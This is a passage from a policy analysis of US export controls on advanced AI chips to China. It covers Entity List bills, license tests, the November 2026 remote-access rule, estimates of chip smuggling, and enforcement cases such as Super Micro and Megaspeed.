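| Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act | Approved by a House committee; introduced in the Senate | The ERC votes within 30 days of a proposal | The ERC by vote, or Commerce by not publishing | Company stays off |
| Commission's 2021 proposal | Recommendation | Agencies apply one another's restrictions | Officials with power to grant a waiver | Company goes on the other lists |

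Only the Shot Clock Act and the commission's 2021 proposal would compel a listing. Wagner's bill and the notification duty in H.R. 4291 would compel a decision, and officials could decide against listing. Under H.R. 4291, a listing on one list would trigger a review for the others even if no official wanted one. Under Wagner's bill, someone in a member department would have to propose a company, but the company would not have to be on any other list. Wagner's bill would therefore suit a newly discovered smuggling front better than H.R. 4291 would.

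### Objections to forced decisions

Opponents can argue that deadlines would make listings more political. A department could time a proposal so that the vote fell just before a summit, or file one to satisfy a member of Congress. The departments that vote also would not deal with all the consequences. If China retaliated against American farmers or cut off rare earths, the US Trade Representative, who has no seat on the ERC, would have to do much of the work of repairing the damage.

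The current system is also political, though less visibly, as the apparent freeze on new Chinese listings suggests. A vote would at least make Commerce state its position to the other departments, and a president who preferred to wait could say so through the appeals system. These are reasons to set a deadline for a decision, but they do not support the Shot Clock Act, which would leave the President no lawful way to postpone a listing once the report had gone to Congress.

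The workload objection is stronger against Wagner's bill than against Section 8531. Section 8531 asks about companies that another agency has already investigated, and many will be easy to rule in or out. Wagner's bill sets no limit on the number of proposals. The ERC was already adding about nine parties a week to the Entity List in 2023. If Defense had submitted the 17 new parent companies from its June list together, ERC members would have had 30 days to study all of them alongside their normal work. Members with too little time would probably vote no or follow the department that wrote the proposal.

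At the same April meeting, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved three bills that could ease this pressure. One would make it easier for BIS to hire highly qualified experts (42 votes in favor), another would modernize its computer systems (39), and the third would station more export control officers abroad (41). Congress would do well to pass them before it imposes deadlines, since BIS has struggled to meet its own.

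Agencies would also have less freedom to choose a proportionate penalty. Wagner's presumption of denial for every item would suit a company that supplies Chinese missile makers, but BIS sometimes prefers narrower terms, as it did for SMIC. Wagner's text permits such terms only if most of the members who voted for the listing agree to them. It would be simpler to force the vote and let the whole committee set the terms, as it does now.

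## What a listing does to a sale of AI chips

The bills in Congress aim to add names to lists faster. But for a company selling advanced AI chips, a listed name is only one of four factors that can make a license necessary. The others are the chip, the country it is going to, and the country where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. For the most powerful chips, those three are often enough to require a license even if the buyer is not listed.

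### The four tests

BIS measures a chip's computing power as "total processing performance" (TPP). It classifies the most powerful chips, judged mainly by TPP, as 3A090 and the servers built around them as 4A090. Related categories cover other equipment that contains such chips, along with software and technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, but a special rule applies the EAR to advanced chips made with American technology wherever they are made. A weaker chip may still need a license for other reasons, but the special rules on destination and headquarters do not apply to it.

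The destination test covers countries in several BIS groups. One group, D:5, consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran and North Korea among its members. Since November 19, 2026, sellers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also includes the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only companies BIS has approved in advance.

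If a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, a seller needs a license to supply it with advanced chips anywhere, even in Berlin or Toronto. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this headquarters test, which took effect in November 2023. BIS repeated it in guidance in May 2026, according to Asia Times.

The last test is whether a party to the sale is listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the licensing requirements for Entity List parties as supplemental to the rest of the EAR, so a listing can only add to what the other tests require. The table shows what a listing adds in a few cases, with Nvidia's Blackwell as the example of an advanced chip.

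| Sale in December 2026 | License needed if the buyer is on no list? | What an Entity List entry for the buyer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chip to Alibaba in China | Yes, because of destination and headquarters | Very little, since the government already keeps these chips from China |
| Blackwell chip to an Alibaba subsidiary in Germany | Yes, because of headquarters | BIS would probably presume denial |
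| Blackwell chip to a Singaporean-owned company in Singapore | Yes, because of destination | BIS would probably presume denial |
| Blackwell chip to a German-owned company in Germany with no Chinese customers | No | The seller would need a license |
| Ordinary server processor to Alibaba in China | No, unless military end-user rules apply | The seller would need a license |

Whether the seller needs a license depends on the list only in the last two rows. A listing therefore matters most for goods too ordinary to fall under the special rules, and for buyers in friendly countries.

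A listing can also matter for chips that are somewhat less powerful than Nvidia's best. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS considers sales of some of these chips to China case by case. The seller must show that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves, and the buyer must keep parties restricted under the EAR's end-user rules from using the chips remotely. Those rules must also not prohibit the sale itself. This route is open to Alibaba because it is not on the Entity List, but a listed company would have little chance of approval.

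Experts have disagreed about what listing Megaspeed achieved. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and Megaspeed's entry lacks a "footnote 4" designation. That designation extends an entry to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers that the special rule on advanced chips already covers these chips. It also notes that the new controls on Singapore only require a license, while the listing adds a presumption that the license will be denied.

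Tom's Hardware has the stronger argument about advanced chips, because BIS kept the special rule's worldwide scope in November. McGuire's point holds for weaker chips made abroad, some of which Megaspeed may still be able to buy without a license.

### What sellers check

A chip seller normally runs the names of the buyer, any intermediary and the end user through the Consolidated Screening List or a commercial equivalent to check whether any of them is listed. This search does not show where the buyer's ultimate parent is, so the seller also has to look at company registers, annual reports or a paid ownership database.

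A Section 1260H or NS-CMIC listing doesn't make a chip sale require a license, and no export rule requires sellers to check those two lists. But some license requirements depend on what the seller knows, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. Once the Defense Department has published a link between a company and the Chinese army, as it did for the lidar maker RoboSense, a seller will find it hard to claim it didn't know if the chips turn out to have a military use. An NS-CMIC listing may be an even stronger signal, because Treasury's test concerns work in defense or surveillance technology.

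The 1260H List can also help a seller apply the headquarters test, because the June 2026 notice lists many subsidiaries under their Chinese parent companies.

BIS's long-standing know-your-customer guidance includes warning signs such as a buyer who is reluctant to describe the end use, or an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business. The seller must resolve such doubts before shipping. For chips going to foreign data centers, the November 2026 rule also requires the seller to find out how the data center checks its own customers, and whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats a data center's failure to provide enough information as a red flag. If the seller cannot resolve it, BIS will presume that the seller knew of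 a prohibited use.

Sellers sometimes blacklist a company before the government does. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform, 17 months before Commerce listed the company. During those months, a server maker that couldn't see Nvidia's list could have searched every government list and found nothing about Megaspeed.

An unlisted affiliate passes a name check because the search covers only names that officials have identified and published. Passing does not mean officials have cleared the company, and a newly formed company may have no trading history to examine. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the headquarters test still applies to advanced chips if the ultimate parent is Chinese.

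### Inspur and its affiliates

Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, is an example of how long these gaps can last. Shandong province owns a majority of the group. On June 24, 2020, the Pentagon sent Senator Tom Cotton a list of 20 "Communist Chinese military companies" under Section 1237, according to Steptoe's *US Department of Defense Publishes List of Communist Chinese Military Companies*. A later Defense Department statement confirms that its first list went to Congress that month. Data Center Dynamics reported that the list included Inspur, Huawei and another server maker, Sugon.

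That listing did not restrict sales to Inspur. The law firm Wiley wrote in *Department of Defense Releases List of Companies Tied to Chinese Military* (2020) that the listing made it possible for the President to impose sanctions. A year later, the Department of Defense (2021) announced that no companies remained designated under Section 1237, as it began publishing the 1260H List.

Commerce listed the parent company, Inspur Group, on March 2, 2023, two years and eight months after the Pentagon's list. It published the entry four days later in BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023). The government said Inspur had sought American technology to build supercomputers for China's military.

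The entry did not cover Inspur's subsidiaries, although American suppliers sold mainly to them. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation republished by The Indian Express, found that companies such as Intel had been dealing with a subsidiary all along. For the next two years, the subsidiaries in China could still buy ordinary processors and other parts that needed no license for China. They could not lawfully buy restricted goods on the parent's behalf, and sellers still needed a license to send them advanced AI chips, because exports of those chips to China were already controlled.

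BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries on March 25, 2025. In its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the bureau said they had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American items. Five are in mainland China or Hong Kong and one is in Taiwan. Sellers need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS has a policy of denying those licenses. All six entries carry footnote 4.

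The main subsidiary's entry gives eight aliases and 19 addresses. One alias, "Wave", is a translation of the Chinese name. BIS evidently wanted name searches to catch as many variants as possible, but the searches can catch only companies it has listed. The same notice added four firms that were involved in Chinese supercomputers and had provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon. Sugon had been on the Entity List since 2019, and officials took almost six years after that to list these suppliers.

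The six did not include Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate. After the 2023 listing, the sign outside an Inspur office in Silicon Valley was changed to Aivres. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, according to the Times and the trade-data firm ImportGenius. More than $3 billion of that was computers containing Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The recipients, including Megaspeed, were data centers and technology firms that serve Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

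Aivres could buy the chips in the United States without an export license because a domestic sale is not an export. BIS may have left Aivres off the Entity List because the list generally excludes American companies, as the Affiliates Rule did. Asia Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that Inspur held 33 percent of Aivres by late 2025, which is also below the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent threshold. A 2023 company filing had described Aivres as wholly owned.

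It is harder to tell whether the shipments abroad needed licenses. At the time, BIS did not require a license just because a shipment was going to Malaysia or Singapore. It required one only if the recipient had a Chinese parent, a party was listed, or the goods were for a restricted company or use. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, told the Times that Aivres operated with the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur. "Are they trying to ban them, or are they not?" he asked. Four officials who spoke anonymously said federal officials had begun looking into the business. Nvidia says it sells to well-known partners who work with it to comply with export rules.

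A second company, Maginfra, shows how little a name check reveals about a new buyer. It is a state-owned company founded in China in 2025, with no direct link to Inspur on paper. But its office is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and many of its patents came from inventors who had worked at Inspur. In six months it imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia, including at least 1,500 priced like high-end AI machines. The trade records do not identify the chips inside, so the prices are only an indication of what the servers contain.

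In 2026 the Trump administration approved a license for Maginfra to receive Nvidia's H200, a chip less powerful than the Blackwell, according to documents the Times saw. Reviewers may have missed Maginfra's apparent connection with Inspur, or they may have known about it and found the H200 acceptable. If BIS had listed Maginfra on the terms it gave Inspur's subsidiaries, its policy would have been to refuse the license.

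### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Much of the computing power that Chinese companies obtained through Southeast Asia came from chips that never entered China. A company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data center and train an AI model over the internet. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

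BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, narrows that position sharply. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it gives, or will give, companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also counts companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Twelve million TPP is about the power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, by a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that share workloads count as one, so dividing chips among linked sites does not avoid the threshold.

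The supplier also needs a license when access is indirect, such as when a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model for Alibaba. A data center operator that obtained its chips lawfully also needs one if it later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. BIS will review applications case by case. Operators that were providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

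An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the tools that online shops and social networks use to rank products and posts. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

The rule's new license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries does not apply to recipients with an American headquarters or parent if the supplier reports each month what it sent and to whom. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American-owned data centers are not exempt from the remote-access requirement. An American cloud company can receive Blackwell chips in Malaysia without a license, but it needs one to rent a large number of them to a Chinese customer.

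The country requirement matters more for Aivres than any listing did. Aivres now needs a license to ship to data centers in Malaysia or Singapore unless the recipient is American-owned, no matter who owns Aivres.

### Who wrote the rule, and whether it is lawful

BIS announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes it as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

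Treasury had to wait for Commerce on the Megaspeed listing, but for this rule it needed no committee vote and no evidence against any particular company. Treasury's influence may end there. Commerce still publishes the rules and issues the licenses, and a case-by-case standard gives Commerce officials a lot of discretion.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Senator Dave McCormick, a supporter, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. A data center that sued could cite the bureau's old advice and its support for the bill. The government would probably answer that the rule controls what happens to American chips, which BIS has power over,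 rather than renting as such.

BIS also says that some past deals were unlawful. The rule's preamble says that the headquarters test has always covered chips supplied on behalf of a Chinese company, such as when that company was the indirect purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS tells violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past deals "contestable". If BIS is right, some shipments to data centers serving Alibaba and ByteDance may have needed licenses before November.

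### What changes for Alibaba

Alibaba's own purchases of advanced chips are largely unaffected, because they already needed licenses in China and, under the headquarters test, everywhere else. The rule restricts its rentals. Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 5,000 H100 chips, almost seven times the threshold, to Alibaba for training AI models. The operator must get a license by February 17 to keep renting them out, and its suppliers need one before they deliver more chips. If Alibaba used the same chips only to rank products in its online shops, the exemption could apply. A shopping assistant that writes its own answers would not qualify, because BIS excludes systems that generate new content.

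Nvidia had set a looser limit than the new rule does. Earlier in November, it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. A center with 10,000 H100s could have met that condition while renting 4,900 of them to Alibaba, whereas the new rule requires a license at about 750 H100s.

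The rule also makes it harder for Alibaba to have its own advanced chip designs manufactured abroad. Foreign chip factories and packaging firms now need a license to deliver a chip in the top category, wherever it is going, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Holland & Knight explains that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain favored countries cannot get that status. For designers with a parent in China, the rule removes two ways a factory could show that a chip falls outside the top category.

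These restrictions do not depend on the Pentagon's designation of Alibaba. ByteDance faces the same limits on renting chips, and so does a Chinese start-up that no agency has listed. If Alibaba wins its lawsuit and leaves the 1260H List, its suppliers will need the same licenses as before.

An Entity List entry would still hurt Alibaba. It would restrict the company's access to ordinary parts and probably end its chance of buying chips like the H200 under the January rule. It is less clear whether it would stop Alibaba from renting computing power below the threshold, because BIS has not wholly withdrawn its old advice that renting is not an export.

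## AI chip smuggling cases and what the agencies knew

Lists and license rules restrict a sale only if the seller knows or should know who will end up with the chips, and smugglers lie about the final buyer. Researchers estimate that several hundred thousand advanced chips had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. In the largest suspected case with a named buyer, Megaspeed of Singapore, officials at five US agencies knew of the suspicions for about a year before Commerce listed the company.

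### How many chips smugglers have moved

Isabel Juniewicz's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. It puts the total through 2025 at about 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power, so a newer Nvidia B200 counts as roughly two and a half of the older H100s. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

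Juniewicz estimated the quantity of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts from 2024 and 2025 cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. She reduced that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and comes to about 700,000. The published estimate combines the two and gives the first more weight.

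The weakest number in the first calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Juniewicz assumed about a quarter, partly based on the figure for tax evasion, but allowed for a range from about a tenth to well over half. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, and the model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The two calculations also share some evidence, so their rough agreement is only limited support for either one.

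The dealer method came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips (CNAS, 2025). The sellers' advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they called the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended their figure to 2025.

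| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years", as of November 2026 | Hardware drawing over 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

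The SemiAnalysis figure is much higher than the others. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, both above the top of Epoch's range. But the conversion divides by the chips' power rating alone. Servers also need electricity for processors, networking and cooling, so the true number of chips could be a good deal lower. SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of another year. SemiAnalysis says the Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion about the scale.

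China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large would justify asking Malaysia for its shipping records.

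Records of individual shipments show far less. The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes, most of which have ties to the government and the defense industry. These institutions bought through companies without credentials, which bundled the chips into larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, so its totals are a minimum.

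### Four cases compared

The table covers three prosecutions and one investigation that has produced no charges. "None reported" means that no account of the case mentions a listing. Prosecutors often leave foreign companies unnamed, so a listing may still exist.

| | Operation Gatekeeper | Thai server orders | Super Micro servers | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | At least $160 million in exports and attempted exports | About $170 million for the first order | About $2.5 billion in purchases; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | At least $4.6 billion in imports; about 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count |
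| Route | US warehouses, false labels, then China and Hong Kong | From the US through Thailand (planned) | US-built servers to a Southeast Asian company, then China | Data centers in Southeast Asia, then China (suspected) |
| Earliest public sign | Commerce stopped a shipment in February 2025 | The chip maker's doubts about the end user, by January 2024 | A BIS investigation | Commerce's monitoring in 2024 |
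| Agencies | BIS, Homeland Security, FBI, Justice | FBI, Justice | BIS, FBI, Justice | BIS, Justice, Singapore police |
| On a US list at the time | None reported; the main company was American | None reported | None reported; prosecutors do not name the buyer | No |
| On a list afterward | None reported | None reported | None reported | Entity List, by Commerce, November 2026 |
| Legal position | One man and his company guilty; two others charged | Three men charged | One guilty plea; one not-guilty plea; one fugitive | No charges; the company denies wrongdoing |

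### The American front companies in Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips that reached China.

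Prosecutors have also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors allege that buyers told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly recruited inspectors for a Hong Kong logistics company and told them not to mention China. The Justice Department said in its announcement that both men are presumed innocent.

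A notice from one listing agency to another would not have helped in the Hao Global case, because the company bought chips inside the United States, where a sale needs no export license, and BIS generally may not put an American company on the Entity List. Payment records were a better source of warning. Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, yet US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). Banks can report such a mismatch to Treasury's financial-crimes unit, which already shares reports with BIS.

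According to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, Commerce agents stopped one of the shipments, containing 32 chips, in Atlanta on February 24, 2025, about three months before Hsu's arrest. BIS and Homeland Security agents in Dallas worked on the case with FBI offices in New York and Washington, so the agencies shared what they knew. The agencies still have to decide whether to list the Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company that prosecutors mention but do not name. Unless BIS lists the companies, other sellers cannot find them in a search.

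### An order that the chip maker stopped

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who said he represented a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware firm for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. He certified that none were going there and had paid more than $20 million by January 2024. But the chip manufacturer could not verify a legitimate end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). Three months later English tried to order 500 servers through another Thai company, and that sale also failed.

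Prosecutors charged English, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly in March 2026, more than two years after the first order. They say the men mentioned "fake" corporate niceties and the price of the chips in China in text messages. The allegations have not yet been proved in court.

The chip maker stopped the first order without the help of a government list, by asking who would use the servers and not accepting a signed form as the answer. Knowing about the failed order would have helped other sellers, since the same buyer came back within months under another company's name. BIS could have warned the main server makers by letter, without publishing anything, if someone had told it about the first attempt. The harmonization bill does not cover that kind of notice, because its duty begins only when an agency lists a party.

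### The Super Micro servers

The Super Micro prosecution is the largest so far. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The indictment describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Workers allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

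Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on November 2, 2026, and that Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it knew nothing of the scheme. Tom's Hardware also reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. The Pentagon did not mention the servers in its published grounds for listing Alibaba.

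The scheme defeated inspection, the government's main means of checking. Prosecutors say that before a Commerce inspection, Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial numbers to them. Security cameras recorded the work. Sun also lied to the inspecting officer about servers that had already gone to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

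According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment, so it had grounds for suspicion. The buyer also had no capacity to store or use so many servers, according to the indictment. Export filings and one honest inspection could have revealed this. Putting the buyer on the Entity List before April 2025 would have required a license for the $510 million of servers that allegedly left in the following weeks. It might also have alerted the chip maker and the shipping companies, but it would have been less effective against insiders at the seller if, as prosecutors allege, they were part of the plot.

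BIS was already investigating, so notice from another agency would probably have added little. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a former law enforcement official who said the case began with export enforcement agents and went to the FBI because those agents were "really stopped up".

Foreign authorities found their own evidence. Prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people connected with Nvidia, Super Micro and three other companies in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They say 74 of the servers reached China, although the shipping papers listed Japan as the destination. Taiwanese police can search offices and question staff in Taiwan, which BIS cannot do by itself.

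### Megaspeed and the disputed year

Megaspeed started in 2023 and quickly became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, by November 2025. CBS, citing records, puts its purchases at up to $13 billion. Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which left roughly 50,000 of those in Bloomberg's count unexplained. The missing chips may be in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, but Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate that some of Megaspeed's chips had reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data center project.

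Commerce's monitoring systems flagged Megaspeed in 2024, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Later that summer, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked BIS investigators for a meeting and told them that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had allowed the contact. The agents refused to meet and reported the request. Justice then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the criminal case, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, which cites The New York Times. The Times did not establish that Nvidia had improperly caused the pause.

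Other departments began pressing Commerce to act on Megaspeed in autumn 2025 and proposed an Entity List entry, but Commerce did not act on the proposal, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Commerce Secretary Reportedly Blocked Crackdown on Suspected Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. In May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio circulated a classified memo to senior officials about Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Officials disagree about the evidence against her, and China calls the accusation groundless.

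President Trump reportedly approved action against chip diversion in May, August and November 2026. Sources told reporters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted, partly because he feared a trade war, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged him over Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room on November 5. Commerce denies that this conversation took place but does not dispute the dates. Bessent made the same complaint on television on November 13.

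Protecting a criminal investigation can justify delaying a listing, but it is a weak reason in Megaspeed's case, because agents had already questioned the company's chief executive and Nvidia had stopped selling to it by June 2025. BIS also did not need proof of wrongdoing to list Megaspeed. Its stated ground was a significant risk that the company would pass advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). Prosecutors had still charged nobody at the time of the listing.

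The delay also reduced what the listing could achieve. In late 2025 a seller could send advanced chips to a Singaporean-owned company in Malaysia without a license, so listing Megaspeed then would have imposed a new requirement. When Commerce listed the company on November 23, 2026, its new country rule had already required a license for such sales for four days. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia cut it off. If that is right, the year's delay gave the company time to buy from other suppliers.

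The notification duty in H.R. 4291 would not have helped, because no agency had listed Megaspeed. The 30-day voting deadline in Wagner's bill might have helped, because it would have required the End-User Review Committee to vote before the end of the year if State or Defense had submitted the proposal in autumn 2025. With Commerce opposed, State and Defense would also have needed Energy's vote, or Treasury's if it had a seat. The Trade Representative, who also wanted the listing, has no vote. Commerce could still have left the result unpublished, as it did with CXMT.

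By one account, US cooperation was a bigger problem than Singapore's. Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they asked for US help in tracing server shipments. Two people familiar with the case told reporters that the help was limited.

Commerce eventually listed Megaspeed and six other companies, including Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix in 2024 and took Speedmatrix's whole business as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says that Apex never diverted a restricted chip and that it will fight the listing. Commerce listed Apex for its ties to Megaspeed but has not put Alibaba itself on the Entity List. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list for its government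 ties.

### What a Treasury listing would add

OFAC does not appear to have put anyone on the SDN List for smuggling AI chips to China. No account of the four cases mentions a Treasury designation, and the November action against Megaspeed came from Commerce alone. OFAC may still have sanctioned a lesser-known dealer under another program. OFAC has sanctioned suppliers of other electronics, and the Justice Department said its technology strike force had contributed to SDN listings.

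Blocking would affect money and subsidiaries, which a BIS listing mostly does not. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. American banks would have to freeze any of those assets under US control, and banks elsewhere would hesitate to handle Megaspeed's dollar payments. Most of the assets are probably servers and buildings in Malaysia, beyond OFAC's direct reach. Americans would also have to stop buying computing time from Megaspeed, lending to it or repairing its equipment, even if no controlled item was involved.

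OFAC's 50 percent rule would also extend the block to unnamed subsidiaries. BIS listed companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. McGuire has also asked about PT Megaspeed International, whose name has the form Indonesian companies use. If Megaspeed owns at least half of it, an SDN listing would cover it at once. A BIS listing of the parent does not cover it while the Affiliates Rule is on hold, though sales of advanced chips to Indonesia now need a license.

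Treasury might also have been able to bypass Commerce by designating Megaspeed under one of the 14 sanctions programs in BIS's 2024 rule, which would have imposed the same export restriction without a committee vote. But those programs cover matters such as terrorism, weapons proliferation, drug trafficking and Russia's war, and the published suspicions about Megaspeed concern commercial Chinese customers such as Alibaba. OFAC would have needed either evidence connecting the chips to a program's criteria or a presidential order creating a program for technology smuggling. There is no public sign that Treasury proposed a designation or a new program.

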